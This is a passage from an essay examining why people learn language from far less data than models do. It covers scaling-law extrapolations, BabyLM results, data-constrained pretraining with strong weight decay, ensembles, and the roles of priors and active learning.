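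By the original formula, a compute-optimal model with 68 million parameters could match the brain-sized model if it trained on 1.7 billion tokens. Nearly all of the brain-sized model's parameters would contribute little, since cutting it to a trillion parameters, a hundredth of its size, would raise its loss by less than 0.03.

Even a model with unlimited parameters would need about 320 billion tokens to match Chinchilla's loss, according to the original formula, or about 190 billion according to the corrected one. Either figure is roughly a thousand times as much language as a person takes in.

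### Are people on a different scaling curve?

Dwarkesh uses the limit to answer a version of step 5. In that version, if a synapse is equivalent to a parameter, the brain is about 20 times larger than a leading model, so models might become as sample-efficient as people if they were another ten or a hundred times larger. Dwarkesh says that even infinitely many parameters would cut the data needed by only about a factor of ten, while people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than models. He concludes that humans are "on a different scaling curve altogether", and adds that different constants would not change the nature of the result.

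His arithmetic is correct, and the other fits support it. If the formula also holds for very large models trained on very little data, adding parameters to current models cannot make them as sample-efficient as people.

A defender of the size explanation can accept this and still argue that the brain's size explains part of the gap. An animal cannot live longer just to collect more data, but evolution can give it more synapses, though they use more energy. For AI companies, text has been plentiful and large models are expensive to run. We should therefore expect brains to be larger than models and to use less data, even if both learned in the same way. This claim is reasonable, but much weaker than the suggestion in step 5 that size might explain the whole gap.

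Two learners with the same learning algorithm could still have different scaling curves. One could have a smaller data term in the formula because it starts with useful knowledge or because its data is more informative.

### Far outside the fitted range

A brain-sized model would have about 6,000 times as many parameters as the largest model in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments, and would be trained on 1/25 as much data as their smallest dataset contained. It would have 500,000 parameters per token.

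In the data that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered, the five runs with more than 2.5 parameters per token did not fit the formula. Some had losses up to 70% higher than models trained with similar amounts of computation. Besiroglu and colleagues could not explain why, and left these runs out of their main fit. Including them raised b to 0.45. With the constants from that fit, the predicted loss of the brain-sized model is 4.1 instead of 3.74, and unlimited parameters reduce the data needed by a factor of only 6.4. This is weak evidence that the formula underestimates the loss of very large models trained on little data, although the five runs may have had unsuitable training settings.

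The formula also describes known results better than it predicts the results of larger runs. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) fitted it to the runs in the same data that used less computation, then used it to predict runs with up to 50 times more. It was clearly less accurate than when they fitted it to all the runs at once, and the errors grew as the difference in computation between the fitted and predicted runs increased.

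Training the brain-sized model on one pass over 200 million tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, roughly a fifth of what Chinchilla used, so the amount of computation would not be extreme. The prediction is so uncertain because of the model's high ratio of parameters to tokens, since the only direct evidence about high ratios comes from much smaller models.

### One pass over the data

Hoffmann and colleagues' experimental models trained for less than one epoch, so every token they processed was new. D therefore measures both how much distinct text a model sees and how long it trains. Only the amount of text matters to the question of what a large network could learn from a small amount of it.

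Chinchilla began training with batches of 1.5 million tokens. At that size, 200 million tokens would be enough for only about 130 updates, so a brain-sized network with 100 trillion parameters would barely have started to learn. Its high predicted loss could largely result from stopping training too soon. A person, by contrast, can think about a conversation again, and the hippocampus replays some experiences during sleep.

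Repeating the text would allow more updates without adding new data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) did this with 200 million tokens and found that larger models kept improving if trained with up to about 30 times the usual weight decay. The Chinchilla formula cannot predict such results because it doesn't distinguish repeated data from new data. The factor of 8.5 is therefore a limit for models that train on each token once, and we can infer little from it about what a large model could learn by training on the same text many times.

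### A fixed training recipe

The constants also depend on the network's design, the training method and the training text. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that researchers should try to increase the exponents with future models and training approaches.

Small changes in the data term can save more data than any increase in model size. If a new method halved the coefficient B and left the other constants alone, the data needed for a given data term would fall by a factor of 2^(1/0.28), or about 12. If the exponent b instead rose from 0.28 to 0.39, the brain-sized model would match Chinchilla's loss on 200 million tokens.

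That second example is optimistic, because B and b tend to change together. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate b at 0.37, much higher than the original value, but their B is also five times larger, so the brain-sized model does no better. Still, the example shows that "a different scaling curve" could mean anything from a modest improvement in training to a completely different kind of learner, and we can't tell from the limit on size where in that range the brain falls.

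### Does a lower loss mean greater competence?

All these calculations estimate how much data a model needs to reach a certain loss, whereas Dwarkesh's comparison with people is about competence. Among models trained in similar ways, loss is a useful guide to competence, and small differences can matter. The original formula predicts a loss only 0.06 lower for Chinchilla than for Gopher, yet Chinchilla correctly answered 67.6% of the questions on MMLU, an exam-style test, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

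Loss is a poor way to compare models with people. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to guess the next token in passages of web text. They got 29% of 18,530 guesses right, while GPT-3 got 56% right. Even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, over about five hours, and did no better than the rest.

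Language models are trained to assign probabilities to tokens, not just to guess the likeliest one, so in a second experiment people judged which of two tokens was more likely to be the real one and how confident they were. From these answers, Shlegeris and colleagues estimated that people had a higher loss than the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. The estimate is rough because participants could choose only 11 levels of confidence and some found the scoring hard to understand. People may also have been at a disadvantage because some tokens are fragments of words. When the researchers counted only whole words in the first experiment, the gap between people and models shrank considerably.

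People therefore have a much higher loss than Chinchilla, even though they can do many things it can't. If we ask how much text a brain-sized model would need to match Chinchilla's loss, we are holding the model to a standard that people don't meet. A loss of 3.64 may be no worse than a person's, but the two can't be compared directly because the texts and tokens differ.

The brain-sized model might still be less capable than a person. Small models with a similar loss cannot hold a sensible conversation. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that a writer needs to find only one good way to continue a sentence, whereas a model has to assign probabilities to all the plausible ones. Knowing how often rare names appear, for instance, lowers a model's loss but is of little use for reasoning. A learner could therefore predict text badly and still reason well, so a test of step 5 would have to measure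 both the loss and the abilities of a large model trained on little text.

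## What happens when models are trained on as little text as a child hears?

After training on 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by age 12, the best small models do almost as well as people on a standard grammar test, but much worse on harder grammar. Larger networks learn more from so little text if training strongly discourages overfitting. The best methods so far improve models as much as having two to ten times the data would, but people learn from thousands to millions of times less data than leading models.

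### The BabyLM challenge

Warstadt and colleagues organised the BabyLM challenge, a competition that began in 2023. Teams can train on up to 100 million words in the Strict track and 10 million in the Strict-Small track. A child hears about 10 million words in the first two to five years. In the first round, about 56% of the text was transcribed or scripted speech, and about 40% came from sources intended or suitable for children.

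At first, teams could repeat the text as often as they liked. In 2025, the organisers limited the total a model could train on, including repeats, to ten times its word allowance. According to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), they did this because children don't go over the same words dozens or hundreds of times, and because unlimited repetition favours teams with more computing power.

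The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". As in Liu and Kim's grammar tests, a model has to pick the grammatical sentence, and guessing would score 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) puts the human score at about 90%, based on 20 people who each judged 335 pairs. The group's combined judgements scored 96%.

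| Learner | Training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, an ordinary small model | 10 million words | 63% |
| OPT | 100 million words | 75% |
| ELC-BERT, best overall in 2023 | 10 million words | 80% |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 85% |
| GPT-BERT, winner in 2024 | 10 million words | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million words | 86% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 2 trillion tokens | 84% |
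| People | – | about 90% |

On this test, the best small models match Llama 2, which was trained on about 15,000 times as much text, so the test is probably too easy to measure what a model learns from the extra text.

Models trained on this little text do much worse on harder tests, such as forming questions. To turn "The boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front, not "is", even though "is" comes first. Linguists have long argued that children hear too few such sentences to learn the rule from examples alone. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models trained on 10 to 50 million words were barely better than chance at forming questions, and that more text did not help. On a wider set of such constructions, a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65%.

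Bazin and colleagues cite research suggesting that children process grammar much as adults do by age five, after hearing about 50 million words. The lower estimates used by Warstadt and colleagues would put that figure at 10 to 35 million. Either way, five-year-olds have heard fewer words than the Strict models' training text contains, and the models were also trained on that text several times over.

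#### What helped and what did not

Changes to the network and its training task helped most. GPT-BERT, for example, learns both by predicting the next token and by filling in hidden tokens. ELC-BERT also learns by filling in hidden tokens. On BLiMP, ELC-BERT trained on 10 million words beat OPT trained on 100 million, so its better method more than made up for having a tenth of the data, although its developers could also repeat the text without limit.

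Many teams tried curriculum learning, which means showing a model easy text before hard text. It rarely helped, although Bazin and colleagues note that some teams did better when they used the model's errors to choose what it trained on next. Adding images did not help much either. Using text that resembled what children hear made no clear difference. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on as much Wikipedia text.

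Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between computing power and scores in the two main tracks in 2025. They also tried to test models by giving them tasks in a prompt, but in-context learning was too weak at this scale. They cite earlier evidence that the network components it depends on form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. With current training methods, a model therefore seems to need far more text than a child hears before it can learn quickly from a prompt.

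#### The 2026 round

Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that the fourth round of the BabyLM challenge added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. Images and interaction with other models no longer have their own tracks, but teams can use them in the main ones, according to the BabyLM website.

On 8 September 2026, the top Strict-Small entry came from Qiushi Engine, an AI system that carried out the research itself, from reading the literature to designing and running experiments. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* that its model averaged 42.25 across nine measures, while the best entries from other teams scored between 40.67 and 41.80. The average combines accuracy with measures such as how well a model predicts human reading times, so it doesn't show what percentage of English a model has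 mastered.

The ten leading entries that Yang and colleagues compare scored 67% to 73% on BLiMP. They scored 36% to 41% on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing would score 37.5%. They also did poorly at tracking objects moved between boxes, scoring 17% to 29%.

These BLiMP scores are lower than ELC-BERT's 80% in 2023, perhaps because teams now aim for a high average over nine measures and can repeat their text at most ten times. The best English BLiMP score with about 100 million words was 80.75% on the leaderboard on 6 May 2026, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). That is also below GPT-BERT's 86%, so these results don't show models catching up with people on grammar.

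### Do children learn faster as they go?

Children learn their first words slowly, but by age two or three many learn new ones quickly. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, asked whether language models speed up in the same way. He used vocabulary checklists that parents had filled in at least three times for each of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months. The children were learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese.

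Frank's model concerns the odds that a child says a word, meaning the chance that the child says it divided by the chance that the child doesn't:

odds = constant × age^κ

The constant depends on the child and the word. κ is 1 if every month of listening adds the same amount of evidence, and above 1 if later months add more.

Suppose a child has an even chance of saying "spoon" at 20 months. If κ is 1, the odds are 10% higher at 22 months, and the chance is 52%. If κ is 11, the odds rise by a factor of 1.1¹¹, or about 2.9, and the chance is 74%. Frank estimated κ at 10.6 to 13.3 in the five datasets, and above 1 for 99.5% of children.

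He also estimated how often children had heard each word before half of them could say it. This number fell steeply with age for nouns, verbs and function words. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, whereas a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo.

For comparison, Frank trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, close to what a three-year-old has heard. He tracked how well the models predicted each word as training continued, and fitted curves whose steepness is comparable to κ. The steepness clustered around 1, meaning that learning did not accelerate. Because these models were trained on the same text several times, he also trained separate models on different amounts of text, from 0.5 to 24 million words, each until it stopped improving. They showed no acceleration either.

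The models' steady progress agrees with the Chinchilla formula. With its original constants, each doubling of the data removes about 18% of the loss that comes from limited data, no matter how much the model has already learned. In children, the corresponding percentage rose with experience.

#### How strong is the comparison?

A curve can be steep even if later exposures don't count for more than earlier ones. A child might start saying a word once they have heard it 100 times, and might hear it at random moments, 100 times on average by 20 months. The chance that the child says the word would then rise from about 16% at 18 months to 84% at 22 months. This is steeper than the curves Frank found, although every exposure counts equally. A high κ could therefore partly reflect a sharp threshold for starting to say a word, whereas a model's predictions improve gradually.

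The fall in the number of exposures is better evidence, because a fixed threshold wouldn't produce it. But it has several possible explanations. Frank notes that children's memory and speed of processing improve over these years, and that they use words they know to work out new ones. Parents' reports depend on how well a child can speak as well as which words the child knows.

The study didn't test whether much larger networks would accelerate, but it causes a problem for the memorisation argument. Young children seem to have an even higher ratio of synapses to experience than adults, yet toddlers may hear a common word thousands of times before they say it.

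### Training on 200 million tokens without a limit on computation

The BabyLM models are small, so they are a poor test of whether size makes up for a lack of data. Kim and colleagues tested this more directly by fixing the data at 200 million tokens of web text and adding computation for as long as it helped. The 200 million tokens are about 150 million words, slightly less than a person hears by adulthood.

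The first experiments used the usual method, which repeats the text for several epochs with a weight decay of 0.1. A model with 300 million parameters improved for a while, then overfitted as the repeats continued. Increasing the size helped little. Even with the best number of epochs for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss than one with 600 million. The lowest loss this method could reach was 3.75.

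The researchers then tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs together for each model size. The best weight decay was 0.8 for the smallest model, with 150 million parameters, and 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, for the two largest.

Each update shrinks every parameter by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. At a learning rate of 0.001, a parameter would halve in about 6,900 updates with a weight decay of 0.1, or about 220 with a weight decay of 3.2, if the data never pushed it back up. Strong decay therefore tends to erase details that help with only a few passages, while training keeps restoring the parameters for patterns that recur throughout the text. Gwern's hypothesis about the brain also requires heavy regularisation, though mainly from large learning steps.

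With these settings, the loss fell steadily as the models grew. The largest had 7 parameters per token, or 140 times the compute-optimal ratio. Kim and colleagues fitted the formula

loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The second term shrinks towards zero as the model grows, so 3.43 is the predicted floor for a single model of unlimited size. Under this formula, a model with 1.4 billion parameters is already within about 0.04 of the floor. Going from there to 100 trillion parameters would remove only that last 0.04.

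This directly challenges step 5 of the memorisation argument, but it depends on extrapolation. The researchers fitted the formula's three constants to only four model sizes. Repeating the fit with different random seeds changed the floor by at most 0.02. This shows that the measurements are consistent, but it doesn't show that the curve continues in the same way for another factor of 70,000 in size. The brain has about 375,000 synapses per token of language, while the largest network had 7 parameters per token.

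#### Several models instead of one

On these data, Kim and colleagues achieved a lower loss than the floor predicted for a single model of any size. They used an ensemble, a group of models whose scores for each possible next token are averaged. It consisted of three models with 300 million parameters each, trained separately on the same text with different random starting values and a different order of examples.

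One explanation for the benefit of ensembles is that many passages contain several useful clues and a single model tends to rely on whichever it learns first, so models with different starting points learn different clues. The members of the best ensembles were trained for more epochs and with less weight decay than the best single models. Each member overfitted more, but some of their errors probably cancelled out.

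| Method | Parameters | Loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual weight decay | Best size tested | 3.75 | Measured |
| Strong weight decay | 300 million | 3.57 | Measured |
| Strong weight decay | Unlimited | 3.43 | Extrapolated |
| Ensemble of eight | 8 × 300 million | 3.32 | Measured |
| Ensemble of unlimited number | 300 million each | 3.27 | Extrapolated |
| Ensemble of unlimited number | Unlimited | 3.17 | Extrapolated |

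The researchers estimated by extrapolation that the usual method would need 2.29 times as much text to match the loss of a single model of unlimited size, and 5.17 times as much to match that of the unlimited ensemble. The gains they measured directly were 2.09 times for a single model with 1.4 billion parameters and 3.75 times for an ensemble of five such models.

#### Getting the gain without the size

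A small model can keep most of the ensemble's advantage. Kim and colleagues used the ensemble of eight to generate new text, then trained a fresh 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. With this method, a form of distillation, the new model reached a loss of 3.36 and kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best single model of that size.

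They then did the same with a single 300-million-parameter model as the teacher and another of the same size as the student. The student did better than its teacher and roughly matched the floor of 3.43, the loss predicted for an infinitely large model.

This is hard to explain if the original model lacked capacity. The network had the capacity to use information in the text that ordinary training did not extract. Generating extra text gives the student more varied examples and, according to one theory, works like an ensemble of teacher and student, but it adds no outside information.

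### How much is a repeated token worth?

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion about size. They measured the value of repetition by asking how much new text would have given the same improvement:

value of a repeated token = extra new tokens that would give the same loss ÷ repeated tokens

Suppose a model reads 100 million tokens twice and ends up as good as one that has read 190 million different tokens once. The second reading, or epoch, was worth 90 million new tokens, so each repeated token was worth 0.9 of a new one. In the main experiments, a token repeated in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a new one.

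Later epochs improve a model less than earlier ones. For models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, the average value of a repeated token fell to half after about four or five epochs. With 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten epochs. These results roughly agree with *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, which found that repeating data for up to four epochs is almost as good as using new data.

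Repeating the training data eventually makes models worse, and larger models get worse sooner. Chai and Xiong trained models of eight sizes on the same billion tokens. The three smallest, with up to 59 million parameters, had not clearly got worse after 64 epochs. The other five had, and the number of epochs that gave the lowest loss fell from 15.3 for 127 million parameters to 3.6 for 2 billion. The two largest models were worse after 32 epochs than after one.

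Their formula for the harm compares a model trained on repeated text with one trained on the same amount of new text:

extra loss ≈ 0.02 × z^1.07, where z = extra epochs × parameters ÷ different tokens

The loss is in bits per byte of text. A model with one parameter per token that trains for five epochs has four extra epochs, so z is 4 and the penalty is about 0.09. Doubling the model's size roughly doubles the penalty. From this and their other results, Chai and Xiong predicted that the best model for a billion unique tokens would have only about 300 million parameters and train for 5.6 epochs. Within the range they studied, using more computation to enlarge the model or add epochs would make the result worse.

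The formula can't hold at a parameter-to-data ratio like the brain's. At 375,000 parameters per token, a single repeat would add about 19,000 bits per byte to the loss, but guessing every byte at random gives a loss of only 8. Either the penalty for repetition levels off as the ratio rises, or something about the training has to change.

#### How the repeats are arranged

The order of repetition matters too. When Chai and Xiong repeated each section of text many times in a row instead of returning to it in each epoch, the loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte, about five times the penalty in the example above.

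Varying the form of repeated text helped when the text was repeated many times. One experiment randomly split the same words into different tokens each time. This made models slightly worse after four epochs or fewer, but after 16 it prevented most of the harm from repetition. Between 4 and 16 epochs, loss rose by 0.22 bits per byte in an ordinary model and by 0.05 in one trained with varied tokens.

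### Does regularisation explain the disagreement?

Kim and colleagues found that larger models kept improving on a fixed amount of text, while Chai and Xiong predicted that extra size would eventually hurt performance. The most obvious difference between the studies is that Chai and Xiong used no weight decay. They say that the best size depends on the training method and that strong weight decay could allow larger models to keep improving.

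Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, provide the best test of this explanation. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to a billion parameters and compared weight decays of 0.1 and 1.0, keeping the learning rate and other settings the same. They then added a penalty for overfitting to the Chinchilla formula. In its simplest form, the penalty is

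P × extra epochs × parameters ÷ different tokens

This is almost the same as Chai and Xiong's z multiplied by a constant, though the two groups used different text and training methods. Raising the weight decay to 1.0 cut P by about 70%. A model could then be about 3.3 times as large, or repeat its text about 3.3 times as often, with the same penalty.

The penalty still grows with model size, so a sufficiently large model should get worse if weight decay and the number of epochs stay fixed. Kim and colleagues avoided this by changing both settings as the models grew. They raised weight decay to 3.2, well above the 1.0 that Lovelace and colleagues tested. The best number of epochs fell from 16 for the smaller models to 8 for the larger ones, which agrees with Chai and Xiong's finding that larger models need fewer passes over the same text.

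Even when computation is limited, training a larger model for fewer epochs can give better results. Lovelace and colleagues compared two models trained on 500 million unique tokens with the same amount of computation. One had 700 million parameters and was trained for ten epochs, as the Chinchilla formula recommends, and the other had 2.2 billion parameters and was trained for three. The larger model had a lower loss, 2.88 compared with 3.02.

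Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, replicated Kim and colleagues' main finding with only 100 million tokens. Strong weight decay, tuned together with the learning rate and number of epochs, reduced the loss of a model with 257 million parameters from 3.88 to 3.42. A model with 1.4 billion parameters reached 3.35, so greater size still helped at 14 parameters per token, seven times the ratio of Chai and Xiong's largest model.

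Differences in regularisation therefore explain most of the conflict. We can't say exactly how much, because the studies also use different text and calculate updates differently, and nobody has repeated Chai and Xiong's experiment with only the weight decay changed.

#### What larger models still lack

Even in well-regularised models, size doesn't substitute for data. Xu and colleagues found that reducing the data from 400 million tokens to 100 million raised the loss more in larger models. Extra parameters were therefore more useful when there was more text to learn from, which supports Videau and colleagues' objection to the Chinchilla formula.

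Xu and colleagues also found that hiding random tokens in the input during part of the training helped about as much as training on 1.3 times as much data, even with strong weight decay. The improvement grew from 0.006 in the smallest model to about 0.03 in the largest two, probably because larger models otherwise rely more on memorised details of the surrounding text.

Their study also shows that poor settings can easily make one algorithm look better than another. Diffusion language models learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one. With a weight decay of 0.1, a diffusion model had a loss of 3.60, compared with 3.88 for an ordinary model, which suggested it was much better at learning from limited data. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model no longer had an advantage, with a loss of 3.48 compared with 3.42 for the ordinary model.

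### How much of the gap do these gains close?

The gains in data efficiency are real but small compared with the gap between people and leading models. The table shows how far each gain would reduce a 1,000-fold gap, the low end of the range.

| Method | Equivalent increase in data | What remains of a 1,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding input tokens (Xu and colleagues) | 1.3 times | 770-fold |
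| One large model with strong weight decay (Kim and colleagues) | 2.1 times | 480-fold |
| The same, with unlimited size (extrapolated) | 2.3 times | 440-fold |
| Ensemble of five large models | 3.75 times | 270-fold |
| Unlimited ensemble of unlimited models (extrapolated) | 5.2 times | 190-fold |
| Baseline in *q0* (2026) | about 10 times | 100-fold |

If the gap is a millionfold, a tenfold gain still leaves a gap of 100,000-fold. The gains also can't simply be multiplied, because several of these methods prevent the same kind of overfitting.

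The tenfold figure comes from Slowrun, a contest to reach the lowest loss on 100 million tokens with no limit on computation. The baseline in *q0* already matches a reference series of small models trained on a billion tokens. Kim and colleagues compared their methods with a baseline they had already tuned for limited data, so their smaller figure doesn't necessarily mean their methods are worse.

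Kim and colleagues report a larger gain, 17.5-fold, when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while one model trained on 73 billion tokens with the original settings averaged 39.2%. But part of this gain came from using smaller batches and repeating the text. The model had also already been pretrained, so the result is about learning an additional subject rather than learning a language from scratch.

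It is uncertain whether the gains would carry over to the trillions of tokens that leading models use. Kim and colleagues found roughly constant gains in tests on up to 1.6 billion tokens, which suggests their methods might save a similar proportion of data at larger scales. A fivefold saving would reduce 100 trillion tokens to about 20 trillion, which is still about 75,000 times what a person hears by adulthood.

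However, even the unlimited ensemble trained on 200 million tokens would only match the usual method trained on about a billion. Small models trained on a billion tokens of web text can't reason or converse like a ten-year-old, who has heard perhaps a tenth as much language.

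## Could priors, active learning or a different algorithm account for the gap?

Prior knowledge, well-chosen study material and a better learning algorithm can each greatly reduce the data a learner needs. In video games, changing the algorithm let one program match an older one with 1/500 as much play. The reductions for language are much smaller, except in an experiment where a model inherited its wiring from networks that had already trained on 40 times as much text.

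### Prior knowledge in video games

A prior is what a learner knows or assumes before it sees the data. Suppose a game could follow any of about a million (2²⁰) sets of rules, all equally likely, and each try rules out half of those that remain. A player needs 20 tries to find the right set. A player who already knows that only eight are plausible needs three. The second player looks like a far better learner, even though both learn equally well from each try.

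Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people depend on such knowledge. Players of their game had to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy, without being told so. They redrew the game to hide familiar cues, and a different group of 120 people played each version.

| What the researchers changed | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
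|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders needed an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects looked like plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects had misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As for empty space, and no two platforms looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hid where the objects were | 7.7 | 20.2 |
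| All of these visual cues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When the objects were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. In the hardest version, people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the level. The true slowdown in that version is probably more than elevenfold, because many players gave up before finishing. The researchers raised the pay in response.

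This counts against step 3 of the memorisation argument. The players of the hardest version had as many synapses and as good an episodic memory as the others. They resorted to memorising but learned very slowly, because storing single episodes is not much use to someone who can't tell which parts matter.

But priors don't obviously explain the whole difference between people and programs. In a simpler game, people needed about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 when the researchers hid some of the cues. A program that started with no knowledge of the world needed about 4 million in both cases, so people's advantage fell from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. If hiding every cue slowed people elevenfold in this game too, they would still learn more than 100 times faster than the program.

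But even then they would know a lot that the program did not, such as that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left. Dubey and colleagues also made a version with hidden cues, reversed gravity and scrambled keys, and found it extremely hard even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. The remaining factor of 100 could come from such knowledge, from a better way of learning, or from both.

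Hiding cues probably did not make the game harder to see, because that would have slowed the program too, and most of the changes had no effect on it. The program slowed down, by a factor of about two, only when things of the same kind no longer looked alike. The researchers suggest that this was because its network's design already assumes that similar-looking things are similar.

Priors can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 people went straight to a princess, which ended the game before they found rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

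Many of these priors seem to come from early childhood. Dubey and colleagues cite evidence that infants expect objects to move as connected wholes at two months, group similar things together at three to five months, and recognise individual objects quickly at 18 to 24 months. Prior knowledge helps explain why an adult learns a new game so fast, but it does not explain how a child acquires that knowledge in a year or two.

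### What a genome can hold

Evolution might have supplied some of it. Dwarkesh objects that the genome is too small to hold a trained model's parameters. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, but it holds even less information than that. Each of its roughly 3 billion base pairs is one of four kinds and so carries 2 bits, which makes about 0.75 gigabytes in total. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's parameters take up about a thousand times as much space at 4 bits each, and the strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses would take up about 80,000 times as much at 5 bits each.

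So evolution can't have set every synapse separately. Dwarkesh thinks it found good settings for learning and good goals to learn towards. On this view, people mainly inherit a learning algorithm, and the equivalent of training still happens within a lifetime.

A small genome could still greatly reduce how much data a person needs, because knowledge that takes a lot of data to learn may take few bits to store. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that an adult's knowledge of English takes up only 12.5 million bits, or 0.2% of the genome's capacity. English is far too recent for evolution to have stored its words, but the genome's size doesn't rule out inherited concepts that make any language easier to learn.

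In *Model Connectomes*, Kotar and Tuckute (2025) tested how much a compact inheritance can help. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on 4 billion tokens, then removed the weakest fifth of its connections. They reset every remaining parameter to +0.02 or −0.02, keeping only its sign, and trained the network again. After six generations, about a quarter of the connections were left. The resulting wiring diagram records only whether each connection is positive, negative or absent. It takes about 16 megabytes, or 2% of the genome's capacity.

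A new network then started from this diagram and trained on 100 million tokens, roughly what a child hears by age 10. With a quarter as many connections, it predicted text better than an ordinary network trained on the same tokens. A network with equally sparse but random wiring did worse than both, so the benefit came from which connections remained.

Kotar and Tuckute also thinned a network from 417 million parameters to 109 million. After training on the 100 million tokens, it had about the same loss as an ordinary 124-million-parameter model trained on all 4 billion. The inherited wiring therefore let the last generation reach that loss with about one-fortieth of the data.

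Such wiring would be much harder for natural selection to produce. The earlier generations of networks trained on the same kind of web text as the last one, and the training method adjusted them after every batch. Natural selection acts only on how genes affect survival and reproduction. The method also specifies each connection individually. At one bit per synapse, a diagram for the whole brain would need about 17,000 times the genome's capacity, so a genome would have to contain general wiring rules instead. Kotar and Tuckute say that they do not claim to imitate evolution.

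### Choosing what to learn

In active learning, a learner chooses its own examples. A child can do this by asking a question, picking something up or looking away, while a language model in pretraining gets whatever text comes next.

Suppose an oven has 1,000 settings, and bread burns above one of them. A cook who always tries the middle of the remaining range finds that setting in 10 tries, while one who has to use random settings needs about 1,500 on average. With a million settings, the numbers are 20 and 1.5 million. Gwern notes that exponential savings like this could, in theory, account for the entire gap between people and models.

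Gwern doubts that they do, because children don't seem to choose very well. They watch the same video hundreds of times and explore a new game more or less at random. As a child, Gwern spent weeks making Mario jump into the first pit to hear the sound effects. These are anecdotes, and they leave out the small choices a child makes all day, such as where to look and what to ask. But they make it hard to believe that children come anywhere near the theoretical best.

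The oven example also exaggerates what active learning could do for language. In that example, each try rules out half of the possibilities because one simple rule covers every setting. No single question can reveal the meanings of a thousand unrelated words, and word meanings make up nearly all of Mollica and Piantadosi's total. With arbitrary facts, a learner saves time only by skipping what it already knows. Skipping known material might still help language models, since much web text is repetitive, and some BabyLM teams did better when they used a model's errors to choose its next text.

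#### Innate rewards

People may also learn efficiently because evolution gave them useful desires. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* discusses Adam Marblestone's proposal that the genome encodes a set of rewards, including food, social approval and satisfying curiosity, that direct learning throughout life. Unlike a trained network, this set of rewards could be small enough to fit in a genome.

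The best evidence for this comes from curious programs, which try to predict what will happen next and get a reward when they are wrong. This draws them towards unfamiliar places. The program that finished the simple game for Dubey and colleagues worked this way. A standard program without curiosity had not come close to finishing after 10 million steps, because the game gave no reward until the end. The essay also mentions Agent57, which used rewards for novelty and beat the standard human score on every game in a set of 57 Atari games.

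Curiosity can therefore lead a program to rewards it would otherwise never find. But it doesn't make the program as quick as a person, since the curious program still needed 4 million key presses.

### Practising inside a learned model

Reinforcement learning is learning from rewards by trial and error. In model-free learning, a program adjusts its behaviour directly after each real attempt. In model-based learning, it also learns a world model, which predicts the result of each action, and uses the predictions to plan or practise.

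A maze has 20 rooms with four doors each, and only one sequence of five doors leads to the prize. A program that tries random sequences needs 1,024 attempts on average, or about 5,000 moves. A program that records where each door leads has to open each of the 80 doors once, with some walking in between. It can then check all 1,024 sequences without moving, so it does just as much searching as the first program, but mostly inside its model of the maze.

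*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to 26 Atari games. One part of the program turns the screen into a compact internal state, and another predicts the next state and reward for any action. A third part suggests promising actions, and a fourth estimates future rewards. Before each move, the program samples up to 8 actions and runs 16 short simulations to compare them. Training then makes the program more likely to suggest the action that did best in the simulations.

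The program also learns repeatedly from old games. The rewards that followed a position early in training reflect how badly the program played then, so it later searches again from the stored position with its latest networks and learns from the new result. With the published settings, it trains on 256 stored steps for every new one, so it trains on each real step about 250 times on average.

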